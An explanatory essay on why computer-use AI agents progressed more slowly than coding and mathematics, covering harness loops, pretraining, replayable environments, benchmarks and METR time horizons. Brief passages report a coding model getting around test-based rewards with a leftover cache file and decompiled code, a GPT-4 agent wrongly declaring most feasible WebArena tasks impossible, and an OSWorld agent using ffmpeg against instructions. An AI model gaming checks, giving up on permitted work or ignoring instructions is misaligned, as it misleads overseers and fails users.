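# Why computer-use agents progressed more slowly than coding and mathematics: pretraining data, video context, bot detection and replayable environments

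## What computer-use agents do and how they differ from coding agents

A computer-use agent is an AI model that completes tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. According to *Computer Use Survey*, common motivations for research on these agents are automating tedious work and making computers easier to use for people with disabilities. In 2024 and 2025 these agents were far behind the models that write code or do mathematics. In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found it odd that computer use had improved much more slowly than coding or mathematics, since its results should be as easy to check. For example, a check can confirm whether an Etsy order exists.

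### The agent loop

The model never touches the computer itself. A separate program, the harness, passes it pictures of the screen and carries out whatever actions it requests. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for developers who build on that company's Claude models, uses the example of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available actions. The model usually begins by requesting a screenshot.
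2. The harness captures the screen and sends the image. The model converts it into tokens, the units in which it reads and writes everything, text and pictures alike. One screenshot comes to roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens.
3. The model chooses an action and writes it out as a short piece of structured text, for instance a left click at position (512, 742). The numbers count pixels across and down from the top left corner of the screenshot.
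4. The harness turns that text into a real mouse click, normally inside a virtual machine or container, which is a sealed-off computing environment that can't damage anything outside it.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model replies in plain text instead of requesting another action.

Anthropic's version has 17 actions. Most are basic mouse and keyboard actions, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing, but one waits while a slow application loads and another zooms in on text too small to read. A single model response can include several actions, such as a click on a search box followed by typing. If the click fails, the harness has to skip the typing, because the text would end up somewhere else. OpenAI and Google document much the same loop for their own models.

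A computer-use agent has to find the exact spot on the screen that an instruction refers to, which researchers call grounding. If its clicks miss, nothing after them works, as Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns. Clicks can miss because of a simple scaling mistake. The harness often shrinks a large screenshot before sending it to the model, and if the developer forgets to scale the model's coordinates back up, every click is off. The model also has to notice what its click did. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after every step and judge the result before moving on.

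### Pixels and page structure

Some agents get only the screenshot. Others also get a text description of the page's contents, which makes their job much easier.

Such a description has two common sources. One is the page's HTML source code, which the browser turns into a tree of elements. The other is the accessibility tree, a labelled list of elements that browsers and operating systems keep for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. It holds each element's role, name, value and state, as Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree* explains. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a line of the list might describe a link named "Getting started" and tag it ref_2. The model can then request a click on ref_2, and the harness finds the link, so the model doesn't have to work out where it is on the screen.

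The tag keeps working if the page layout shifts a little, and the list for a typical page often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes combining page structure with a screenshot as more reliable than using pixels alone. In a method between these two, called set of marks, the harness draws a label over each button or field in the screenshot and the model picks a label.

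But the tree covers only what the page exposes. A drawing surface, an embedded video or a remote desktop window often has no useful entry, so the agent has to go back to screenshots and coordinates. The tags also expire when the page changes substantially. Reading the tree therefore works on much of the web, but not on some of the software that people most want to automate.

These differences make agents hard to compare. *Computer Use Survey* points out that the same model can perform very differently depending on which of these inputs it gets. A result for "computer use" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the agent received. The actions vary too. OpenAI recommends letting its model GPT-6 Astra write short scripts that move the mouse or control the browser, with loops and conditions where needed. Such an agent uses a computer by writing code, which makes it hard to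 distinguish from a coding agent.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers train both kinds of agent in broadly the same way. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads existing text and repeatedly predicts the next token. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct tokens. Over trillions of tokens from the web, the model learns language, facts and a great deal of programming.

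In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. According to *2025 LLM Year in Review* by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), the standard recipe until 2025 was pretraining, then training on example answers, then reinforcement learning based on human ratings. That year developers added a major new stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which are scores from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

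Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes the procedure in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The training system picks a problem, lets the model attempt it several times (each attempt is called a rollout), scores the attempts and updates the model's weights. In the simplest version of this method, the update depends on each rollout's reward minus the average reward for all rollouts on the same problem.

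Suppose the model makes eight attempts, a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and two attempts pass. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives each success a signal of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the actions in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing, no matter how easy the task was to check.

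Pretraining matters so much because a model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. Cursor's researchers tested how pretraining affects reinforcement learning on a smaller model. They gave three versions different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then ran identical reinforcement learning on each. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more reward it later earned. Three versions of one model are limited evidence, but the result is in the expected direction.

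Reinforcement learning also needs a great many attempts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* acknowledges that a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single score at the end makes it hard to tell which decisions helped and which hurt. More attempts average out some of that noise, but the number a developer can run depends on the task.

### Adding a feature and buying a product

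Coding agents and computer-use agents can both be given tasks with a clear right answer. A coding agent might have to add a missing feature to a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project, while a computer-use agent might have to buy something in an online shop. A typical instruction in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) is to buy a particular product in size 8 and black and complete the checkout.

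A coding agent runs in the same loop as a computer-use agent, but it reads text instead of screenshots. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model requests a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation and decides what to do next. The conversation, like a computer-use agent's screenshots, has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The coding agent's actions are also text, either typed commands or edits to files, and much of this text is similar to the model's pretraining data.

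The harness checks the result by running the project's tests, which are small programs that compare what the feature does with what it should do. Cursor produces such tasks in bulk by giving an agent a working project with many tests and having it delete one feature while keeping the rest running. The task is then to rebuild the feature, and the tests supply the reward. Models can sometimes get around this check. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party API, the interface through which a program uses someone else's software. Still, the check is automatic and needs few resources, and Cursor's monitoring tools caught both cases.

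Undoing an attempt is trivial because the repository lives in a container that the developer can throw away. Cursor's system can also save a running environment, including its memory, and branch off copies from the middle of an attempt. The developer can run a thousand copies at once, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster. The system must still set up, prepare and reset an environment for every attempt, as *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. That is engineering work on the developer's own machines, though, and it doesn't require an outsider's permission.

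In the shop, the agent sees a product page with photographs, prices and menus, either as pixels alone or as pixels with the element list. Of the 45 shopping tasks in the benchmark just mentioned, 30 can be solved from the text and 15 require visual cues. The agent acts by clicking a colour, choosing from a size menu or typing in an address field. The size menu can be hard to operate. Anthropic says Claude may have trouble using a mouse on dropdowns and scrollbars, and recommends keyboard shortcuts instead.

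Patel is correct that the question of whether an agent bought the right thing has a definite answer, but it is hard to check automatically because the record of the order is on the shop's server, where researchers can't see it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works around this for 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. Its software monitors the browser's traffic and intercepts the final request that would place the order. A second AI model then examines the recording of the run and compares the request with the one a human sent for the same task. For the two agents whose runs people also graded, this model agreed with the human verdict about 93% and 85% of the time. That agreement is decent, but the method is a weaker check than running a test suite, and it required a human demonstration of every task.

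A purchase is also hard to undo. It charges a card and starts a shipment, so OpenAI tells developers to keep the user in control of purchases. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by blocking the final request before it reaches the shop. This only works when that single request is the only irreversible step, so they left out payments with no safe point to intercept and tasks with a series of irreversible steps. Everything before the final request, including logins and searches, still happens on the real site.

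Developers can't run a thousand copies of an agent on a live shop. Patel expects Amazon to detect a thousand agents going through the same checkout and block them. Far fewer seem to be enough to trigger blocking, since anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked the agents Zhang and colleagues tested, although the benchmark has only about one task per website. Prices and stock on a live shop also change, so the last attempt may not face the same problem as the first.

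Developers can run many copies of a graphical program if they own the software, but nobody outside Amazon has the software behind its shop. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes training on 2,000 virtual desktops in parallel, each restored to a clean state after every attempt. *ComputerRL* (2025) reports several thousand at once, though its virtual machines initially used a lot of processing power and became unstable in large numbers. Each attempt may not need a full virtual machine. According to *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), many attempts can share the same running application if each has its own copy of whatever can change.

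Patel's essay gives four possible causes of the slow progress. During pretraining, models get far less high-quality multimodal data, meaning images and video as well as text. Video and screenshots fill the context window much faster than text does. Live websites detect and block automated visitors, which keeps agents from practising on them in bulk. Finally, it takes a lot of labour to build replayable environments, which are copies of websites and applications that developers can reset to the same starting state and run many times in parallel.

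## First attempts to train agents on screens, 2016 to 2022

Researchers ran into most of these obstacles years before Patel listed them. Between 2016 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to use a screen, mouse and keyboard, and struggled with rare rewards, too few demonstrations, bulky video and websites that kept changing. Starting with almost no knowledge of language also held the agents back a great deal.

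### Universe

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training agents on ordinary software. The announcement, *Universe* (2016), describes about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games made in Flash. Each program ran in a container behind a remote desktop. The agent received the screen as pixels, up to 60 times a second, and sent back mouse movements and keystrokes. OpenAI therefore didn't need a program's source code, though it asked companies such as Valve for permission to use their games.

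Most of these programs didn't provide a score that reinforcement learning could use. Flash games store their scores in memory in too many ways, so OpenAI built an image-recognition model to read the score off the screen. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward.

Agents learned when they scored points often. After an hour of training, one scored +17 at a very fast version of Pong, while people scored −11, on a scale from −21 to 21. Some browser tasks were much harder because an untrained agent clicks and types more or less at random. It almost never fills in a form correctly that way, so it has no successes to learn from. OpenAI solved these tasks with behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict what a person did in the same situation.

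Universe also ran in real time, so the program carried on whether or not the agent acted. OpenAI warned in the software's instructions that the agent couldn't take "thinking breaks". Over the public internet, the agent took about 150 milliseconds to see a change and respond to it. That is quicker than the average person, but the delay fluctuated, so the same keypress could have different effects on different attempts.

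Live websites were a problem even then. For a flight-search task, OpenAI used cached recordings of the travel sites to avoid spamming them or booking lots of real flights.

Karpathy worked on the part of Universe that operated web pages. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project had been "way too early". In his view, the rewards were so sparse that an agent mashing keys would use enormous amounts of computing power and learn nothing. Developers had to build language models first, and they now train computer-use agents on top of them. This is one participant's hindsight, but it fits what OpenAI saw in 2016, when agents used human demonstrations to solve browser tasks that had been hard to learn by trial and error.

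OpenAI later abandoned Universe for Gym Retro, a platform for old console games. These run in an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can save its entire state. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used 58 save states from three Sonic the Hedgehog games and returned the game to the same one after every attempt. The game also moved forward only when the agent acted, which removed the lag.

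Exact replay lets an agent memorise a sequence of button presses instead of learning to play. Nichol and colleagues therefore delayed some of the agent's actions at random. Even so, a simple script that repeated its best button sequences without using the screen image scored 1,904. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained separately on each test level, scored 1,489, and people scored 7,438.

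Replay did not fix the problem of rare rewards either. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) acknowledges that existing algorithms struggled with games that had sparse rewards or required planning more than a few seconds ahead. OpenAI had also gained its reliable resets by giving up the websites and office software that had made Universe interesting.

### World of Bits and recorded websites

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) tried to make the web replayable. Crowdworkers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on real websites with a mouse and keyboard, while the system saved the HTTP traffic, meaning the requests each browser sent and the replies it received. An agent could later practise on the saved replies without contacting the site. The pages and prices were therefore the same on every attempt, and the agent could not make a real booking.

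Shi and colleagues describe the result as an "offline approximation" of the website. A recording contains only what came up while somebody was recording. If the agent searches for flights on a date that nobody tried, it gets no saved reply. The saved pages also have no working shop behind them, so a new order can't appear in the customer's account. Recording therefore works best for looking something up along a predictable route, and badly for tasks that change something.

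The project also produced MiniWoB, short for Mini World of Bits, a set of 80 small artificial web tasks. In the easiest, the agent has to click a particular button, and in one of the harder ones it has to reply to a contact in a simulated email program. Since the researchers wrote the pages, they could reset them at will and check the results with code. OpenAI compared the set to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to test image recognition. Agents completed a range of the tasks, but the paper's conclusion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, was that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

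In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) extended the MiniWoB tasks into MiniWoB++. They attributed agents' slow learning to sparse rewards, since one mistake while booking a flight, for example, can ruin the whole sequence of actions. They used guidance to narrow the agent's choices at each step so that it would succeed by chance sooner.

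In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on smaller, program-generated tasks, and it reached 100% success on several difficult environments without any human demonstrations. But the agent acted directly on page elements without steering a mouse pointer, which makes the search for a successful sequence of actions far shorter.

### Millions of demonstrations

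Five years after World of Bits, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the plain combination of imitation and reinforcement learning in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022). They concluded that the 2017 work had mainly lacked data. Shi and colleagues had collected 17 hours of human activity for it, and imitation alone had solved only 5% more tasks than random behaviour.

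Humphreys and colleagues had 77 people record over 2.4 million demonstrations of MiniWoB++ tasks, which took about 6,300 hours. On average, each demonstration took about nine seconds and each of the 104 tasks had about 23,000 demonstrations. The researchers discarded the roughly 5% of demonstrations that failed and cut out moments when people did nothing. They then trained the agent both to earn rewards for completing tasks and to predict what the demonstrators had done, giving the two objectives equal weight.

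The agent matched the human average across the whole set but scored zero on two tasks. One was to repeat a random sequence of button presses, but the agent saw the screen only about twice a second and missed some of them. The other was to find and delete a file by typing commands into a Unix terminal.

The agent did far worse without demonstrations and far worse with imitation alone, so it needed both imitation and reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept only a thousandth of the demonstration data, about six hours, the agent memorised the examples and did not do significantly better than with reinforcement learning alone. Performance kept improving with more data, up to the full set. Humphreys and colleagues could train only one agent for each condition, but these differences are too large for that to matter much.

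The agent received the page's list of elements as well as the pixels. Its performance fell by 75% when the researchers removed the list, and by less when they removed the pixels, so its human-level average doesn't show that it could operate software by sight. Relying on the list is unusually easy in MiniWoB++, because even the shapes in its drawings appear in the page structure. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that most software doesn't make this information so readily available.

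They defend the amount of data as a one-time cost, arguing that research into algorithms that need less data can easily cost more than collecting extra demonstrations. That seems right for 104 miniature tasks, but it is harder to accept for all the software in the world if each task needs 23,000 demonstrations. Some skill did carry over between tasks, as an agent trained on all of them together needed less practice on each one than agents trained on single tasks.

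### Inverse dynamics models and Minecraft

The web has a huge amount of video of people using computers, but it lacks action labels, the records of which keys the person pressed and how they moved the mouse. OpenAI points out that text doesn't have this problem, because a language model's "action" is the next word.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a cheap way to fill in the labels for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Their method relies on an inverse dynamics model, which looks at the screen before and after a moment and infers what the player did. It works as follows:

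1. Paid players play the game while a recorder saves the screen along with every keypress and mouse movement. The team used 1,962 hours of this labelled video.
2. The team trains the inverse dynamics model on these recordings. It looks at 128 frames at a time, about six seconds, and predicts the action at every frame. On recordings kept aside for testing, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.
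3. The team collects Minecraft videos from the web, about 270,000 hours in all. A filter removes segments from other versions of the game and segments with distractions such as logos or the player's face, which leaves about 70,000 hours.
4. The inverse dynamics model goes through these videos and labels each frame with its best guess at the action.
5. A separate model learns to play by behavioural cloning on the newly labelled videos. For every frame it predicts the player's action, and training makes the guessed label more likely.

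The two models use different frames to estimate an action. If a clip has frames o₁ to o_T and a_t is the action at moment t, the inverse dynamics model estimates p(a_t | o₁, …, o_T), the probability of each action given the whole clip, including the frames after t. The playing model estimates π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t), which uses only the frames up to t, because later frames don't exist yet when an agent is playing.

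Working out which key a player pressed is much easier when the model can also see later frames. If the inventory window opens in the next frame, the player has almost certainly just pressed the inventory key. A model given only past frames has to predict the keypress by inferring what the player is trying to do. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model used data about a hundred times more efficiently than behavioural cloning. They estimate that 100 hours of labelled play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results. At the $20 an hour they paid, recording 70,000 hours directly would have cost $1.4 million.

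After this pretraining, the model could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. But it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44.

Pretraining made a much bigger difference once reinforcement learning began. To get a single log, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive frames. An agent that presses it at random half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing so, or about one in a billion billion. An agent that started from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably. The researchers trained the pretrained model further on videos of the early game, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people given the same goal,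 and made the easier iron pickaxe more often than they did. Cursor's later experiment with coding models also suggested that better pretraining improves the results of reinforcement learning.

Baker and colleagues expected the method to work for computer use too. They mention navigating websites, using Photoshop and booking flights as tasks that are hard to learn by reinforcement learning and have no large labelled datasets. Their agent already used a mouse and keyboard, and had to drag items between slots in Minecraft's menus, much as people drag files between folders. None of the five steps is specific to games, and researchers later applied inverse dynamics models to ordinary screen recordings.

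There were good reasons for caution, though, because the method assumes that a program's responses are much simpler than its user's intentions. That is plausible for Minecraft, but an office worker uses many programs, each with its own responses. Some actions, such as copying text with a keyboard shortcut, also usually change nothing on the screen. The paste that reveals the copying may come minutes later, well outside a six-second clip.

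To save computing power, the team shrank each video frame to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which the game's menus were still recognisable. A spreadsheet would be unreadable at that size. Even with such small frames, training the playing model took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

### What language models changed

By 2022 researchers knew that imitation worked if there were enough demonstrations, and that a small labelled set could make a much larger amount of video usable for training. They also knew how to give an agent the same starting point every time, as long as they chose console games or wrote the web pages themselves. Nobody had shown that any of this would work on the software people use in their jobs.

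These agents could also barely read. The agent that Humphreys and colleagues built had a vocabulary of 370 words, learned from scratch, and all other words shared 1,000 slots. MiniWoB++ even supplied the text that this agent had to type. The Minecraft model could not take instructions, except in a preliminary experiment with video captions that made it only weakly steerable.

Language models acquired this missing knowledge in pretraining. *Computer Use Survey* gives the example of booking a flight, where the agent has to understand which airline and dates the user wants and know not to buy a $10,000 ticket. A model that has read much of the web doesn't need 23,000 demonstrations to learn that. It can also read a page's element list, the input the DeepMind agent depended on most. It is therefore more likely to succeed occasionally, which reinforcement learning requires. However, reading doesn't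 teach a model where to click on an unfamiliar screen, and developers still need an online shop they can reset.

OpenAI later returned to its old project, this time using a language model. Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, traced the agent's history to around 2017. The team's codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder.

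## How far computer use fell behind coding and mathematics, 2023 to mid-2025

Language models let researchers give agents much harder tasks than those in MiniWoB. WebArena and OSWorld became the standard benchmarks for these tasks. When they came out, the best agents completed about one task in seven or eight, while people completed about three in four.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used working websites, whereas the recordings in World of Bits had no working shop behind them. The researchers used open-source software to build an online shop, a discussion forum, a copy of the programming site GitLab and a system for managing a shop's content, and filled these with data from real sites. They also added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Everything runs in containers, and a script returns each site to the same starting state. The researchers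 avoided live websites partly because their content changes unpredictably and partly because of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out.

The benchmark has 812 tasks based on 241 templates. One task is to find out when the user last bought shampoo, and another is to delete a particular scammer's reviews. A few are impossible, such as finding a phone number the shop doesn't list, and the agent should recognise this.

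If the task is a question, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, and GPT-4 judges answers that could be worded in many ways. If the task changes something on a site, the program inspects the result, often by querying the site's database. For a purchase, it checks whether the order exists. This is the check Patel had in mind for Etsy, and it is easy here because the researchers own the shopping site.

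Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of the tasks and completed 78.24%, averaging 110 seconds per task. About half of their failures were slips such as misreading the question or leaving out part of the answer. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41%.

The agent chose numbered elements from the page's element list, so misplaced clicks can't explain that score. It sometimes failed because it gave up too easily. When told to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Without that instruction, its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. It was also inconsistent, solving every version of only four of the 61 templates the researchers examined. For example, it might copy one repository but fail to copy all of a company's repositories.

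### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended testing from websites to the whole desktop. Its 369 tasks run on a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, with ordinary programs including the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. The researchers found many of the tasks in forums, tutorials and how-to videos. The agent has to work across several programs in 101 of the tasks, and 30 are infeasible, for instance because a user had asked about a feature that doesn't exist.

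OSWorld's tasks start in the middle of a person's work, because that is when people usually want help. The system restores a saved snapshot of the virtual machine, copies in the necessary files, opens the programs and arranges the windows. The tasks have 302 starting states. When the agent finishes, a script collects evidence, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and a function compares it with the expected result. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the function checks whether any are left.

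Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions, some of which were difficult to write. Checking Thunderbird's accounts, for example, required reverse-engineering tools to decrypt the account information. Nine computer science students spent over three months and about 1,800 hours on the benchmark, or almost five hours per task. That is manageable for a test with 369 tasks, but reinforcement learning needs many more tasks.

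For the human baseline, computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. The best model, again GPT-4, completed 12.24%, working from the accessibility tree without seeing the screen. The best result from screenshots alone was 5.80%.

Students completed between 70% and 75% of the tasks with every kind of software, whereas models' results varied widely. Given both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, GPT-4o completed 41.67% of the operating-system tasks but 6.16% of the office tasks. Typed commands are enough for many operating-system tasks, such as forcing a program to close, but not for making text bold on a slide. Agents sometimes used commands even when the instructions told them not to. One agent was told to cut a clip from a video with GIMP but used ffmpeg, a command-line video tool.

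Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents had often written a detailed and correct plan, then missed the button. A missed click could open a pop-up or an unrelated program, and the agent often couldn't get back to the task. On 28 tasks that agents handled relatively well, moving the windows, shrinking them or cluttering the screen lowered the success rate by 60% to 80%. The researchers thought the agents lacked practice because the internet has few detailed records of people operating software.

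### Claude and Operator

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that developers could use to operate a computer. Using only screenshots, it completed 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Anthropic warned that the model still had difficulty with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

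Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that raising the limit from 15 steps to 50, along with better instructions, increased the OSWorld score to 22%. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from running out of steps. With 15 steps, the model completed 54.2% of the operating-system tasks but only 7.7% of the office tasks.

Three months later OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. The model completed 38.1% of tasks in OSWorld and 58.1% in WebArena, again working from the screen alone. It completed 87% in WebVoyager, which tests agents on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps, but OpenAI acknowledges that most of those tasks are relatively simple.

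Eight days after Operator, OpenAI released o3-mini, a model for mathematics and programming. Its scores in the table below come from *o3-mini*, a profile by Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, and from The Decoder. On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems in open-source Python projects and pass tests it can't see. MATH is a collection of competition problems at five levels of difficulty, and AIME is a harder competition for high school students.

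| Benchmark | People | October 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025: Operator's model or o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 72.36% | 14.9%, or 22% with 50 steps | 38.1% (Operator) |
| WebArena | 78.24% | – | 58.1% (Operator) |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 49.0% | 49.3% (o3-mini) |
| MATH | – | 78.3% | 96%, hardest level only (o3-mini) |
| AIME 2024 | – | 16.0% | – |

By then OpenAI also had a stronger coding model, o3, which it had announced in December 2024 with a SWE-bench Verified score of 71.7% (InfoQ, *OpenAI Announces ‘o3’ Reasoning Model*).

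These percentages are hard to compare across tests. In October 2024 Claude scored about the same on AIME as on OSWorld, but AIME challenges the best students in the country, while a typical OSWorld task takes a student two minutes. Claude was therefore much further behind people at operating a computer than at mathematics. Still, progress on OSWorld wasn't slow, as the best score rose from 22% to 38.1% in three months.

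### METR's time horizons

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, puts such different tests on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR had earlier found that time horizons on software and research tasks were doubling every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. In the new study, it tested whether the same was true in other domains.

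METR ran almost no new tests. It took nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people need, and assumed that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task in a regular way:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR's software tasks had an average β of about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time task length doubles. A model with a horizon of ten minutes would complete about 65% of five-minute tasks and 35% of twenty-minute ones. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

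Researchers can estimate both h and β from results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks. For OSWorld, METR had only each agent's overall score, so it assumed β was 0.6 there too. It then chose the value of h that made the predicted average over all tasks match the actual score.

The median OSWorld task took people 112 seconds, but they succeeded only 72.36% of the time. METR divides human times by 0.7236 to account for failed attempts, which raises the median to about 155 seconds. If every task took exactly that long, Operator's 38.1% success rate would correspond to a horizon of about 88 seconds.

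The time horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Those for the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubling at similar rates. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other domains. It left video-understanding tests out of the main comparison because a video's length was a poor guide to how hard the questions were.

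The figure of two years follows from the size of the gap and the doubling time. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, which would take about 23 months at four months per doubling. A 40-fold gap would take 21 months to close, and a 100-fold gap would take 27. The result depends more on the doubling time, because at seven months per doubling a 50-fold gap would take more than three years to close.

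### A lower level or a slower rate

A field can be behind because its level is lower or because it is improving more slowly. If the horizons for coding and computer use both double every four months, the gap stays 50-fold and computer use stays 23 months behind. If computer use takes six months per doubling while coding takes four, the gap grows to 200-fold after two years. METR found slower growth for Tesla's driver-assistance software, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months.

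METR found a lower level of performance in computer use, which doesn't quite fit Patel's later description of the field as improving much more slowly. A lower level and a slower rate of improvement may have different causes. Missing pretraining data or a later start by developers could easily make agents begin at a lower level and then improve at the normal pace. An obstacle that makes every round of training harder, such as websites blocking agents, would more naturally slow the rate.

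However, the evidence for the similar rate is much weaker than the evidence for the large gap, because it depends more on the assumed β. In the simplified calculation above, a score of 38.1% means a horizon of 88 seconds if β is 0.6, 50 seconds if it is 0.3 and 117 seconds if it is 1.2. All of these are far shorter than the horizons for coding. But the rise from 12.24%, the best score at OSWorld's release, to Operator's 38.1% represents 2.5 doublings if β is 0.6, about five if it is 0.3 and just over one if it is 1.2. The estimated doubling time could therefore easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

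METR acknowledges this and says its uncertainty about OSWorld is high. It took human times from a chart and a table in the original paper, and agent scores from a public leaderboard, where developers combine models with different supporting software. Without results for individual tasks, METR couldn't check whether longer OSWorld tasks are harder for agents. Xie and colleagues offer some evidence that they are. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, completed 16.78% of the tasks that took people under a minute and 4.59% of those that took over three minutes.

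METR also lengthened the human times for OSWorld to account for failures but didn't do so for its own software tasks. If anything, this small inconsistency makes the gap look smaller than it was. OSWorld also had faults, and its website announced a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025, so scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable.

Even with perfect data, two benchmarks would be weak evidence about computer use as a whole. METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks, which are cheap to run and score and therefore easy to train on. It also had too few fields with short horizons to predict whether such fields would catch up or stagnate.

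### Programming through the screen

METR compared different tasks as well as different ways of working. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) kept the tasks the same and varied how agents could operate VSCode, a popular program for writing code. It used 20 examples of each of 15 kinds of software engineering task, ranging from writing short functions and fixing bugs to recreating a web page from a picture.

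In one condition the agent saw screenshots and used only the mouse and keyboard. In the other it could also edit files directly and run shell commands, with the results returned as text. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, completed 22.9% of the tasks through the screen alone and 50.7% with the two extra tools. The same model completed 48.8% in a harness designed for coding, so those two tools were enough for the general agent to match the coding harness.

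Working through the screen accounts for the difference between 22.9% and 50.7%, because the model, its knowledge of programming, the tasks and the automatic checks were the same in both conditions. The screen-only agent could in principle have edited any file through VSCode's menus and windows, but it did this badly. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions to complete, it scored 25%. The agent with tools scored 100% without using the screen at all.

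Agents made some basic visual errors. One agent, asked to change the column at which lines wrap, typed "50" into the settings page's search bar instead of the column width field. Another described an input field that wasn't on the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck also tried labelling the buttons and fields, a technique called set of marks, but agents then picked the wrong labels. The researchers found at least one such visual error in 95% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts. That is surprising for a model trained to operate screens, though they suspect its training included few programs as crowded as VSCode.

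Apart from problems with vision, an earlier Claude model often didn't use VSCode functions that it could operate. It succeeded 25% of the time when it had to rename things throughout a project, and 75% of the time when the instructions told it to use VSCode's own rename and move functions. The extra tools made no real difference on a category that included changing VSCode's settings, with scores of 40.0% through the screen and 38.3% with the tools. This makes sense, because agents relied entirely on the screen for the settings tasks even when they had the tools.

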